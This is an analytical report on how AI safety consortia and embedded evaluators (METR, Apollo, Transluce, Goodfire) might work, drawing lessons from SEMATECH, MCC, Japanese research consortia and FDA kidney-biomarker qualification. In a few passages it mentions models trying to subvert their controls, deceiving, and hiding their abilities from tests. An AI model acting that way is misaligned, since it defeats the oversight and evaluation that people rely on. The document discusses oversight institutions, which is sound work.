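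Anthropic redacted nothing from an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although older terms gave the company a veto over publication. But the three METR researchers had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report. Evaluators with more access tend to see more that they cannot publish, so the public has to rely more on their judgement.

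OpenAI followed on 16 November by making agreements with four organisations and set each one's access separately. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

- **Apollo Research** has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its task as finding out whether models try to subvert the controls on them and whether anyone would notice.
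- **Transluce** has a six-week placement to review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that the company's own tests missed.
- **Goodfire** is studying the internal workings of models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make models safer, though it will also publish some.

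Goodfire's role is the closest to a research exchange, because it gives OpenAI's staff a method they can use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the role looks much like contract work. He welcomes the agreements and considers all four organisations good choices, but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

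Other researchers have made the same complaint. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee outside an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

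| | SEMATECH assignees | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Develop shared methods and take them home | Assess risks and inform the public | Assess alignment and safeguards, and in Goodfire's case help to improve them |
| Access | The consortium's own projects | Employee-like | Limited to what each assessment needs |
| Who gets the results | Member companies | The public, after redactions | The public, after redactions, and OpenAI's staff |

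The rules on publication also differ. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from inaccurate gossip, but an employee's warning could remain unpublished if nobody can find a document to support it.

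Embedded evaluators could still spread good practice. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its staff can see which kinds of monitoring work better and press the company with weaker monitoring to improve. But they cannot pass one company's confidential methods to the other, whereas an assignee could pass on a method that consortium members had developed together. A consortium that wants companies to adopt its research would therefore need its own staff exchange.

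### The revolving-door objection

People who move between an agency and the companies it oversees may go easy on a past or future employer. They may also come to see problems as the company does, without any thought of personal gain. This revolving-door objection applies to embedded evaluators as well as to officials.

Evidence from other fields is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But a 2015 study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, found signs that those who later joined law firms had been tougher in enforcement, perhaps because toughness showed their skill. The effect seems to depend on what a future employer rewards. An AI company might prefer to hire either an evaluator who finds serious faults or one who keeps quiet about them.

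Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. But in 2009 David Beim, a professor at Columbia University, reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's oversight before the financial crisis and found that its staff had been too deferential to the banks. US law bars senior examiners from working for a bank they oversaw until a year after they leave the regulator.

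SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is much weaker than a bank supervisor because Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. He also doubts METR's independence. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for financial auditors, who generally may not audit people they have lived with or dated.

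METR's November assessment prominently disclosed how much Anthropic had redacted, which is some evidence that METR won't protect its host. But an evaluator that expects to lose access after a harsh report still has a reason to soften the next one, and only a law or a long contract would remove that reason.

Organisations can limit conflicts of interest in several ways. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially. OpenAI's protocols provide for disclosing conflicts and for cooling-off periods. Academics who join federal agencies under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act must stay out of official decisions in which they or their university have a financial interest. The Defense Department's staff exchange also bars company employees from seeing trade secrets that would be commercially valuable to their employer.

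Strict rules can defeat the purpose of an exchange. If an engineer helps UK AISI build a test but cannot work on it for a year after returning to her company, her knowledge will be out of date before she can use it. A narrower rule would let her help design the test and run it at her company, but prevent her from judging her employer's models, influencing contracts or seeing rivals' confidential results.

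## How results enter company practice: evidence from semiconductors and computing

An engineer who brings a new method back from a consortium needs her colleagues to understand it, see why it is useful and find time to adapt it. Most of the evidence on how companies adopt such methods comes from chips and computing, where rivals have run consortia since the 1980s.

### The expertise a company needs first

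In 1990 Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal introduced the term "absorptive capacity" for a company's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and use it commercially. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the company already knows. A company's own research therefore produces findings and also trains people who can understand findings from elsewhere. A company that stops working in a field may fall so far behind that its staff no longer notice useful new findings.

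Suppose a consortium publishes a test for whether an AI model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested. A company with no specialists could run the code, get a good score and feel reassured. With the same paper and software, a company that has studied the problem would know to ask whether the model had failed to recognise this particular test, or had recognised it and behaved well for that reason.

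A consortium therefore can't fully replace its members' own safety teams, and the companies with the weakest teams may get the least from it. They may also be less likely to join. Sakakibara, in *Strategic Research Partnerships in Japan*, reports that companies with stronger research capabilities joined government-sponsored consortia more often, as did companies that had taken part in earlier ones. This makes consortia hard to evaluate, because members that do better than other companies may have been better to begin with.

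### SEMATECH changes course

SEMATECH, which began in 1987 with 14 members, is the consortium economists have studied most closely. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that each member paid 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year. The Defense Department matched these payments with up to $100 million a year. Because of the limits on members' payments, a company with sales of $20 million would have paid 5% of them, and one with sales of $3 billion only 0.5%. Small chipmakers such as Cypress Semiconductor complained that they could not afford the fee or spare their best engineers.

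SEMATECH's members got early access to its results. Equipment makers that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year, and only members could license the consortium's inventions for the first two years. Early access discouraged free riding, but it also kept the equipment makers from selling to some of their customers. After equipment makers and non-members protested, SEMATECH suspended the one-year rule in late 1991. Members kept the right to buy new machines six to nine months before anyone else.

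SEMATECH originally planned to improve manufacturing by running production lines in its own factory. Intel's Gordon Moore recalled in a National Research Council volume that American factories got 80 to 90% of their silicon wafers through the production line, while Japanese factories got 98% through. But some members expected SEMATECH to give them the next generation of chip technology, and others wanted joint research on manufacturing. The consortium also found that it could learn little about manufacturing without running a factory at full volume, which its charter did not allow it to do commercially.

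SEMATECH shifted its focus to the companies that made chipmaking machines. Many were small firms with a single product, and they were falling behind Japanese suppliers. In 1991 about $130 million of SEMATECH's $233 million budget went into projects with equipment makers, up from less than $30 million two years earlier. Rivals could cooperate more easily on this work, since every member bought such machines and would benefit if they broke down less often.

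LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced in January 1992 that they were leaving SEMATECH, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that the consortium had stopped developing advanced manufacturing processes and was giving money to suppliers instead. SEMATECH invested $75 million in GCA, an American maker of machines that print circuits on wafers, but GCA still closed. CSIS describes the investment as perhaps the consortium's biggest failure.

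In 1994, SEMATECH's leaders announced that they would stop asking for federal funding, which Moore said surprised people in Washington. The funding ended in 1996, after a total of about $850 million. Members then paid more, foreign chipmakers joined, and in 1999 the consortium became International SEMATECH. Frazier's call for a time-limited "SEMATECH for AI" therefore resembles the subsidy more than the consortium, which continued long after the original problem had eased. Moore was disappointed that almost no new American companies joined, although the number of US chip companies had grown rapidly.

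### From the consortium to the factory floor

Much of SEMATECH's work reached factories through improvements to the machines that chipmakers bought. A chipmaker that bought a more reliable machine benefited from the research without having to understand all of it, so working through suppliers reduced the absorptive capacity each member needed. Executives from member companies told government auditors that they had begun to buy more equipment from American manufacturers because of SEMATECH. This is better evidence of adoption than praise for the consortium's meetings, because buying a machine and running it every day is full adoption.

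SEMATECH also made the machines easier to evaluate. Engineers tested a new machine by itself and used computer models to predict how it would perform in a full production line. This was as accurate as building the whole line and 25% faster. The consortium developed a model of what a machine would cost over its working life, so that buyers could consider more than the purchase price.

Members compared their factories through blind benchmarking. Each company submitted about 50 performance measures and could identify only its own figures in the results. One company found that it paid the highest electricity rate in the group and persuaded its supplier to lower it. Others learned that they were behind their competitors. In another project, a team found that the pumps used most of the power in one machine, worked out when each could idle, and got the manufacturer to change the settings.

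These were modest, practical problems, and most of SEMATECH's work was similarly practical. *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium* reports that about 80% of SEMATECH's research money went to projects that it expected to produce usable results within one to three years. According to CSIS, assignees, who were often senior engineers, argued for the new methods when they returned to their own companies.

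An AI safety consortium could copy several of these practices. It could build a test into software that developers already use to evaluate their models, so that running it takes little extra effort. It could also compare members anonymously on how long they take to fix a serious jailbreak. If a company was the slowest of six, its safety team could use the result to make a stronger case to managers for more staff. But a company that found itself ahead could also relax.

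### The returns that advocates quote

The best-known estimate of SEMATECH's value comes from Intel, which invested about $17 million a year and believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better yields and more efficient production. Irwin and Klenow repeat the estimate and trace it to a May 1992 article in the trade magazine *Electronic Business*. Intel was not a neutral judge, since its co-founder Robert Noyce had been SEMATECH's first chief executive.

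The comparison is also easy to misread because it is between a total and an annual payment. If Intel saved that much every year, it got back 12 to 18 times its investment. If the savings built up over about four years, Intel had invested roughly $68 million by then and got back three to four times as much. That would still be an excellent return, but it assumes that Intel would not have made the same improvements by itself.

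Moore said that by the early 2000s Intel was paying more in tax every quarter than the government had spent on SEMATECH in total. The comparison shows how successful Intel became, but it is almost no evidence of how much the consortium contributed to that success.

Advocates also point to the recovery of the American chip industry, which regained the lead in world market share by the mid-1990s. Over the same period, the dollar also fell, a trade agreement limited Japanese competition, and demand shifted from memory chips to microprocessors, in which American companies were stronger. SEMATECH's former chief executive William Spencer acknowledged many of these causes in the National Academies volume, but he thought the consortium had clearly played a part.

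In a study published in 1996, Albert Link, David Teece and William Finan tried to measure the benefits of SEMATECH project by project. They sampled projects completed by April 1993, asked member companies what each had been worth to them, and calculated the rate of return on the members' investment. The companies' answers are closer to evidence of use than market share is, because each company had to say what it gained from a particular result.

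But as *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) points out, the companies had never systematically tracked those gains, so their answers were partly guesses. When a company would not give a number, the researchers counted the benefit as zero, so they thought their estimate was probably too low. Looking only at completed projects could have raised the estimate if SEMATECH had abandoned its worst ideas early. The study also left out benefits to outsiders.

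### Did members spend less on research?

Irwin and Klenow took a different approach and compared members with other chip companies. They wanted to know which of two explanations for SEMATECH was right:

- **Sharing.** Members stop duplicating one another's work, so they can learn as much as before while spending less. Companies would have good reason to do this without a subsidy.
- **Commitment.** Members agree to pay for research that helps the whole industry and that none would fund alone, so their total spending rises. A subsidy is easier to justify in this case.

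The two explanations can both be true, but they push spending in opposite directions. Irwin and Klenow set out the sharing case in a simple model. Suppose 14 companies of equal size each pay 1% of their sales and the government doubles the money. SEMATECH's budget is then equal to 28% of one company's sales. Let θ be the value to a member of a dollar of SEMATECH research, compared with a dollar of its own. The member can cut its own research by 28θ% of sales and know as much as before. After paying the 1% fee, its total research spending falls by

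(28θ − 1)% of sales.

Under the commitment explanation, spending could rise by at most the 1% fee.

The data came from the published accounts, from 1970 to 1993, of 71 US companies that the financial database Compustat classed as semiconductor firms. Only six of the consortium's 14 members were among them: AMD, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron, National Semiconductor and Texas Instruments. Members such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard were missing because chips were not their main business. The analysis allowed for each company's usual level of research, its spending the year before, its age, and industry-wide changes in each year.

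| | Before 1988 | From 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Members' research spending, as a share of sales | 10.5% | 11.4% |
| Non-members' research spending, as a share of sales | 7.4% | 11.3% |

Members' research spending rose, but much less than other companies' did. After the adjustments, Irwin and Klenow estimated that membership had lowered research spending by 1 to 1.8 percent of sales. Using 1.4 percent as a typical figure and members' 1991 sales of $20.7 billion, they calculated a saving of about $300 million a year. They concluded that the results fitted the sharing explanation better. Members' profits also rose relative to those of other companies, but they could not tell from the data whether members' productivity did.

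A fall of 1.4 points implies that θ was about 0.09, so a dollar of SEMATECH research replaced about 9 cents of each member's own research spending. That is a small amount for one company, but it adds up to $1.20 across 14 members. Without the government's half of the money, the same formula gives each member a saving of only 0.2% of sales, which is barely worth the effort. Members nevertheless paid more after the subsidy ended. Either SEMATECH had become more useful, or members were getting something from it that the model leaves out.

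The main difficulty is that companies chose whether to join. The analysis can correct for lasting differences between companies, such as one always spending heavily on research, but not for a company joining because it was about to change its spending anyway. Irwin and Klenow tried to solve this problem by using company size to predict membership, but size was a poor predictor. They could also measure only the difference in research spending between members and non-members, so if SEMATECH's progress forced other companies to spend more to keep up, the members would seem to have cut back.

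Flamm and Wang reexamined the same data and found more fundamental problems. Twelve of the 71 companies were not directly involved in making or designing chips. Only 11 were large, broad-based chipmakers, and these included all six members, which meant that much of the comparison was between large companies and small specialists. Flamm and Wang could not reproduce many of the published results, even with some of the original data and code. One estimate, published as a fall of 1.04 points, should have been 0.01.

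Flamm and Wang then added 46 companies and five more years of data. The estimates became less certain and changed with the choice of companies and years. To the extent they trusted any of the estimates, they thought SEMATECH had probably reduced members' research spending somewhat. But they argued that this finding could not show whether the consortium was worthwhile or deserved a subsidy.

They argue that shared research can lead a company to do more of its own. In a hypothetical case, two companies must each do $6 million of preliminary work before a $4 million project that would earn $8 million. Alone, each would spend $10 million to earn $8 million, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $7 million and the project is profitable. Their combined research spending rises from nothing to $14 million.

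The same uncertainty would apply to an AI company that cut its safety budget after joining a consortium. It might have saved money efficiently by no longer building tests that others had already built. But it might also have lost the people who understood those tests, which would reduce its absorptive capacity just as more outside research became available. Total spending would look the same in both cases, so an evaluator would need to know which staff had left and what they had worked on.

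A study by John Horrigan, which Flamm and Wang summarise, looked at share prices after SEMATECH announced technical advances. Shares in members that used their own chips in computers and other systems, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, gained strongly, while shares in specialist chipmakers such as Intel gained little. Some non-members also seemed to benefit, so investors apparently expected the results to spread beyond the companies that had paid for them.

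Flamm and Wang were certain only that a substantial share of members kept paying after the subsidy stopped. This is good evidence that those companies valued SEMATECH, though the three that valued it least had already left.

### What worked in Japan

SEMATECH is only one consortium, but economists could compare many designs in Japan. The government there sponsored 237 consortia between 1959 and 1992, with 1,171 companies taking part, according to Sakakibara.

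Branstetter and Sakakibara's early study, *Japanese Research Consortia* (1997), found that companies that took part often spent more on research and got more out of it. Irwin and Klenow found the opposite effect on spending at SEMATECH. One possible reason for the difference is that many Japanese consortia brought together companies with different skills. Sakakibara distinguishes consortia that share costs, whose members tend to be alike, from those that share skills. A company that joins to learn from others may have to spend more on its own research to make use of what it learns.

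Branstetter and Sakakibara's later study, *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), covered consortia that began between 1980 and 1992, about 145 of which had usable data. With help from officials at the Japanese Patent Office, they identified the types of patent that matched each consortium's goals. They then counted how many such patents each member applied for before, during and after the project, and compared the members with similar companies that had not taken part.

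In the simpler comparisons, members' patenting rose much more than that of the other companies, but the gain was only about 5% in the strictest comparison, which allowed for lasting differences between companies and between projects. The drop shows how much selection can exaggerate a consortium's effect. The 5% figure is based on patents granted in the United States, where Japanese companies tended to seek patents only for their more promising inventions.

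The members' advantage in patenting tended to shrink four to eight years after a consortium began, when many consortia were ending, and then grew again. Patents from the joint research often belonged to the consortium, which gave companies a reason to hold back good ideas until it ended. Members may also have needed time to build on what they had learned. The study cannot separate these two explanations, but if an AI consortium claims ownership of everything its members discover together, some may save their best ideas for later.

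Because many companies took part in several consortia, Branstetter and Sakakibara could ask in which ones the same company did better.

| Feature of the consortium | How they measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Similar technology | Overlap between members' patents | Clearly better |
| Competition in the same markets | How often members sold the same types of product | Usually worse, but the evidence is weaker |
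| Basic rather than applied research | Survey of research managers | Better |
| Central management | Survey of research managers | No clear effect |
| Larger budget | Official figures | Little or no effect |

Consortia seem to work best when members understand one another's technology but don't compete for the same customers. The leading AI developers build models that work in much the same way, so they should find one another's research easy to use, but they also sell to the same customers. In a consortium of AI companies and the banks, hospitals or carmakers that use their models, members would compete less directly but have less technical knowledge in common.

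The finding on basic research supports the idea of a pre-competitive stage, since companies have less to compete over when a product is far from market. However, the researchers had survey answers for only 53 consortia. Measuring results by patents also favours basic research, because a company can patent an idea it never uses.

Two other studies in the same tradition found effects of similar size. A study that NIST (2002) published on consortia funded by the US Advanced Technology Program estimated that joining one more consortium in a year raised a company's patenting that year by nearly 8%. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), from an American technology think tank, reports that Japanese companies raised their research productivity in robotics by 13% after joint research with the government. The study it cites, by Sébastien Lechevalier and colleagues, measured productivity by patent quality,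 using indicators such as how often later patents cited a company's patents, so the 13% does not show that the companies made better or cheaper robots.

Branstetter and Sakakibara also learned from interviews that companies often ran their own research alongside a consortium's when they thought a technology would sell. This makes the consortium's benefits harder to measure, because nobody knows how much the companies spent on these parallel programmes. It also fits the theory of absorptive capacity, since the companies most interested in using the results did their own research instead of waiting for the consortium's.

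### A consortium whose members struggled to use its work

The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) had plenty of talent and money, but its members often failed to use what it produced. American computer and chip companies founded it in 1982 in response to Japan's plan to build a new generation of intelligent computers. It was based in Austin, Texas, first led by Bobby Ray Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency, and grew to about 20 members. Unlike SEMATECH, it began without federal money. Its researchers worked on chip packaging, design software, databases and artificial intelligence, often with goals up to ten years away.

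David Gibson and Everett Rogers studied MCC for years and published *R&D Collaboration on Trial* in 1994. MCC's founders had thought far more about organising the research than about how member companies would use it, and getting results into those companies was one of the consortium's hardest tasks.

MCC struggled to get its research into member companies partly because of how it was staffed. It had expected members to supply many of its researchers, but Inman thought too many of the people they offered were not good enough, so he hired heavily from outside. This raised the quality of the research, but the outside hires had no former team at a member company to return to and did not know which managers there might want their work. SEMATECH also insisted on strong candidates, but its members supplied far more of them.

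Access rules were another obstacle, because each member could see only the results of the research programmes it had funded. These rules dealt with free riding inside the consortium, but they also made it harder for researchers in different programmes to combine their work, and for a member to discover that a programme it had not joined had solved one of its problems.

The technology often needed more work. For example, researchers wrote an early version of ORION, a database system, in the programming language Lisp for a specialised workstation. A company that sold ordinary business computers would have had to rework it before its customers could use it. MCC's researchers tended to regard their job as finished once a prototype worked, when a product team still had most of its work to do. A member company developed a prototype further only if it had its own staff who understood the technology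 and a budget for adapting it.

Earlier research by Gibson and Raymond Smilor found that technology was more likely to move from MCC to its members when researchers and users talked often and directly, when they were close in location and culture, when the technology was easy to understand and demonstrate, and when individuals had something to gain from the transfer. An engineer who adopted a rival laboratory's idea took on extra work and risk, and might get less credit than for inventing something.

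One exception was NCR, which used MCC's expert-system software in a tool for advising chip designers. In the 1990s MCC turned to shorter projects and set up new companies to sell some of its technology, a way to reach the market without waiting for members to act. Members voted to close MCC in 2000.

Different measures of success help explain why MCC's experience seems to conflict with the Japanese evidence that basic research suits consortia best. The Japanese study counted patents, which a company can file long before it has a product, whereas MCC's members wanted technology they could sell. Many of the Japanese companies also did parallel research in their own laboratories. MCC's difficulties were not entirely due to its organisation, because no one could have achieved some of its goals in the 1980s, especially those in artificial intelligence.

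### Why safety results may travel differently

A chipmaker that adopts a better manufacturing method usually makes money from it. A factory that raises the share of wafers that make it through the line from 85% to 95% has about 12% more finished wafers to sell from the same starting material. The engineer who proposed the change can point to the extra revenue, and rivals will want to copy the method.

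If an AI safety test finds a serious fault, the company often has to delay a release, pay for more work or turn away some customers. If it finds nothing, the company has paid for reassurance. Companies can therefore have the expertise to use a result and still not use it, which the theory of absorptive capacity does not explain.

Some safety research has commercial value. Companies want to prevent theft of their models, and customers will pay for an AI agent that does not delete their files. The history of the chip industry is a reasonable guide to how quickly such results might spread, but a much poorer one for tests of whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, because passing them wins few customers.

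The usual measures of success would also be misleading for an AI safety consortium. Safety researchers generally publish their methods instead of patenting them, so patent counts would leave out most of their work. A company that took a safety test seriously might lose market share to one that ignored it. Members' willingness to keep paying was the most convincing evidence in SEMATECH's favour, but it would be weaker evidence here, because an AI company may value a safety consortium for its effect on regulators and the public.

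More direct evidence would come from release records that show which tests a company ran on each model, what score would have stopped the launch, and whether a bad score ever did. A consortium could also run an experiment in which it published 20 tests and randomly chose ten for extra help, such as code adapted to each member's systems and an engineer on call. A year later, evaluators would count how many tests from each group members had added to their release checks. Because the same companies would receive both groups, the comparison would not be biased by unusually careful companies choosing to join. The experiment would measure the effect of the extra help rather than of the whole consortium, but none of the studies of SEMATECH or Japan could isolate even that.

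## How results enter agency practice: evidence from medicines, air pollution and vehicles

Research tends to reach agencies more slowly than companies. A company can adopt a safety test as soon as the right manager agrees, whereas an agency normally also needs legal authority and a written procedure, and often has to invite public comment. But a regulator's decision can change what every company in an industry does.

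### Five routes into an agency

Outside research can enter an agency's work in five main ways.

| Route | Who decides | Rough time | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Agency officials, often after public comment on a draft | Months to a few years | Companies learn which methods the agency is likely to accept, but do not have to use them |
| Regulatory qualification | A review team and a senior official at the regulator | Ten months in a fast case, often many years | Any company may rely on the test for a stated purpose |
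| Reference to a private standard | Members of a standards body, then the agency | Often two to three years for the standard, plus the agency's own process | A rule, contract or guidance document points to the standard |
| Purchasing terms | The White House budget office, and each agency's AI and contracting staff | Weeks or months for one contract | Suppliers have to meet the terms to make the sale |
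| Binding rule | The head of the agency, usually after public comment and White House review | About four years on average for 16 rules that Congress's auditors studied in 2009 | Every company that the rule covers must comply |

An agency might first recommend a test in guidance, see how companies use it, and make it compulsory years later. Binding rules usually need the strongest evidence, because companies can challenge them in court.

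The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires US federal agencies to use technical standards from private, voluntary consensus bodies instead of writing their own, unless using them would be unlawful or impractical. An agency must explain any exception to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Under OMB's Circular A-119, a consensus body must be open to interested parties, balance their interests, follow due process, hear appeals and seek general agreement, though not unanimity.

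A consortium that admits only a few large AI developers would not be open or balanced enough to qualify for the legal preference, though agencies could still use its work. The consortium could instead give its method to an open standards body, which would bring more scrutiny but probably add a few years. NIST is trying to give standards bodies a head start with its "zero drafts".

Purchasing can be quicker. OMB issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. The first, M-25-21, covers agencies' own use and requires extra precautions for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. An agency has to test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and provide human oversight. Agencies had a year to comply, after which they had to stop using any high-impact system that fell short unless their chief AI officer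 granted a waiver.

The second memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchases and applied to new solicitations from October 2025. It directs agencies to write contracts that let them keep testing and monitoring a system after they buy it. In December 2025 OMB added M-26-04, which requires contract terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality for large language models.

These memoranda create demand for tests but leave the choice of test to each agency. Two agencies that buy similar chatbots could therefore check them in quite different ways. A consortium with a good test would have to persuade each agency separately to use it, or persuade OMB to recommend it to all agencies.

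### Shared tests for kidney damage

Some experimental drugs damage the kidneys. Before companies give a drug to people, they test it on animals and check for kidney damage, partly with two long-established blood tests, for creatinine and urea nitrogen. Both substances build up only once the kidneys stop filtering properly, so the tests often miss early damage. A pathologist can see the damage in kidney tissue under a microscope, but this usually means killing the animal, so the method is unsuitable for monitoring volunteers in a trial.

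Researchers had found several proteins in urine that seemed to give earlier warning of kidney damage. Such a biomarker (a measurable sign of what is happening in the body) was of little use to a company unless regulators accepted it, and regulators had little reason to trust a marker that one company had tried on its own drugs. To solve this problem, the Critical Path Institute, a US nonprofit, organised the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium with scientists from 16 drug companies. According to Technology Networks' *FDA, European Medicines Agency to Consider Additional Test Results When Assessing New Drug Safety*, researchers at Merck and Novartis identified and tested the kidney markers, then shared their findings with the other members for further study. The companies lost little by sharing because they competed to sell medicines, not tests for kidney damage in rats.

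The consortium considered 22 markers, found too little data on many of them and submitted seven to regulators. Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) contributed their own experiments. In most of the studies, researchers gave rats different doses of a substance for one to three weeks, measured the markers and examined the kidneys.

| | Novartis | Merck | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of studies | 19 | 20 | 4 |
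| Substances that damage kidneys | 8 | 11 | 4 |
| Substances that do not | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| Markers tested | KIM-1, clusterin, cystatin C, β2-microglobulin, total protein | KIM-1, albumin, trefoil factor-3 | KIM-1 |

Analysts scored each marker by the probability that a randomly chosen rat with kidney damage has a higher reading than a randomly chosen rat without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The European Medicines Agency's *Final Conclusions on the Pilot Joint EMEA/FDA VXDS Experience* (2009) gives the results from Novartis's rats. For damage to the kidney's tubules, creatinine scored 0.72, urea nitrogen 0.75, and KIM-1, a protein that injured kidney cells release, 0.89. For damage to the kidney's filters, creatinine scored 0.55 and cystatin C 0.90.

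The three laboratories also got similar results for KIM-1, the only new marker they all measured. Each calculated the level of KIM-1 that would indicate damage while giving false alarms in no more than about 5% of undamaged rats. This threshold was 1.87 times the normal level at Novartis, 1.88 at Merck and 1.77 at the FDA, although Novartis used a different strain of rat and the FDA's colony may have had an infection. No company could have supplied this evidence alone, but it was still incomplete because Merck and Novartis never measured KIM-1 in the same urine samples, which would have been a more direct check.

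### How regulators examined the evidence

The consortium sent the FDA and the European Medicines Agency its first submission on 15 June 2007. Reviewers met the companies four weeks later, told them what was missing, and received eight more submissions by late November. The FDA qualified the markers on 14 April 2008, ten months after the first submission. The two agencies had created a joint process in 2004 for reviewing exploratory data, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA, EMA to Consider Additional Drug Safety Test Results* (2008), so the consortium did not have to wait for one.

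*Review of Qualification Data for Biomarkers of Nephrotoxicity* (Blank, De Felice and colleagues, 2009) explains where the FDA's reviewers disagreed with the companies. The consortium preferred to leave out rats that had received a toxic substance but whose kidneys looked normal. It argued that a high reading in such a rat might be an early warning, or that the pathologist might have missed the damage by looking at only one slice of one kidney. The reviewers counted these readings as false alarms because nobody had shown that damage followed. Several of the markers still beat the standard tests under this stricter method.

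The reviewers also worried about bias, because most of the pathologists had known which rats received which dose and might have seen damage where they expected it. The FDA suggested that Merck and Novartis read each other's slides. The consortium instead arranged for an independent pathologist to re-examine a sample.

Another weakness appeared in one of the FDA's own experiments. Rats given the highest dose of mercury had the most severe kidney damage on the scale, but the protein KIM-1 rose less than creatinine did, possibly because the dying cells had stopped making KIM-1. An AI safety test could fail in a similar way if the most capable models were also the best at hiding their abilities.

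The FDA's 2008 decision letter, *Review Submission of the Qualification of Seven Biomarkers of Drug-Induced Nephrotoxicity*, approved only the voluntary use of the seven markers to detect acute kidney damage in rats, alongside standard blood tests and microscopy. The FDA did not qualify them for routine monitoring of people. The European regulator reached much the same conclusion and finalised it in January 2009, after a public consultation. Japan's regulator also qualified the markers for use before human trials, according to *Aminoglycoside-induced nephrotoxicity in children*.

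The narrow scope helped the reviewers decide quickly. They had listed nine limitations in the data, including how few substances the three laboratories had in common. They could accept these because the new markers supplemented the existing tests and did not replace any of them. If a marker missed some damage, the pathologist might still find it.

### From rats to people, and from approval to use

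Regulators took another ten years to qualify kidney markers for use in people. The consortium and a partner organisation submitted their case to the FDA on 27 July 2015, according to the FDA's *Clinical Review of PSTC/FNIH Kidney Safety Biomarker Qualification Submission*. The Critical Path Institute (2018) announced the qualification in October 2018 and called it the first for a clinical safety biomarker in the United States. Six drug companies and the institute had paid for the work. The evidence came from healthy volunteers and from cancer patients taking cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug that can harm the kidneys.

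This decision was also narrow. It covers one score that combines six urine markers, for use in early trials on healthy volunteers when researchers already suspect that a drug may damage the kidneys. As before, companies must keep using the standard tests.

Some evidence suggests that companies use the markers. In *Evaluating the Use of KIM-1 in Drug Development and Research Following FDA Qualification*, Chen, Sanyal and colleagues (2018) searched an internal FDA database, a register of clinical trials and the medical literature, and found that drug developers and researchers used KIM-1 more after 2008 than before. The study did not compare KIM-1 with similar markers that lacked qualification, so its use might have grown anyway as more papers appeared. Aliza Thompson, a co-author, had also been on the FDA's review team.

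*Qualified kidney injury biomarkers demonstrate value during early clinical drug development* describes how Pfizer used the six markers in trials of two drugs that had damaged rats' kidneys. This is close to adoption, because Pfizer applied the method to its own decisions about drugs in development. Hospitals have been slower to adopt KIM-1, partly because there is no agreed standard cutoff, according to *Emerging Biomarkers and Advanced Diagnostics in Chronic Kidney Disease*.

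### Why the US programme slowed down

The kidney project was a pilot. In December 2016, Congress gave the FDA's Biomarker Qualification Program a formal legal process, partly to make decisions more predictable. *Hurry Up and Wait* (Collins, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research, examined the program's record. By July 2025 the FDA had accepted 61 projects but qualified only eight biomarkers, all from projects that began under the older process. About half of the projects had not moved past the first of three stages.

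| Step | Median time | Target |
|---|---|---|
| FDA reviews the first proposal | 6 months | 3 months |
| Researchers develop a detailed plan | 32 months | None |
| FDA reviews the plan | 14 months | About 6 months |

Together, these medians add up to more than four years before researchers submit their final evidence, though this total is rough because the medians come from different sets of projects. Some of the delay came from researchers, who spent longer writing their plans than the FDA spent reviewing them. The FDA also became slower at reviewing first proposals after it published its target times in 2020, taking a median of 13.4 months. Collins and colleagues point out that the programme has no funding of its own and that it is often unclear when researchers can get advice from the FDA.

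The FDA qualified three more biomarkers in November and December 2025, its first since 2018, according to AgencyIQ's *With new incubator, FDA aims to bolster biomarker capabilities*.

Formal approval also does not guarantee use. The FDA runs a related programme for outcome measures, such as questionnaires that ask patients about their symptoms. Yang, Bousnina and colleagues (2025) found in *Has FDA's Drug Development Tools Qualification Program Improved Drug Development?* that the agency had qualified seven of 86 measures, after an average of six years. Only three of the seven had supported the FDA's assessment of a medicine, and none had been the main measure of whether a drug worked.

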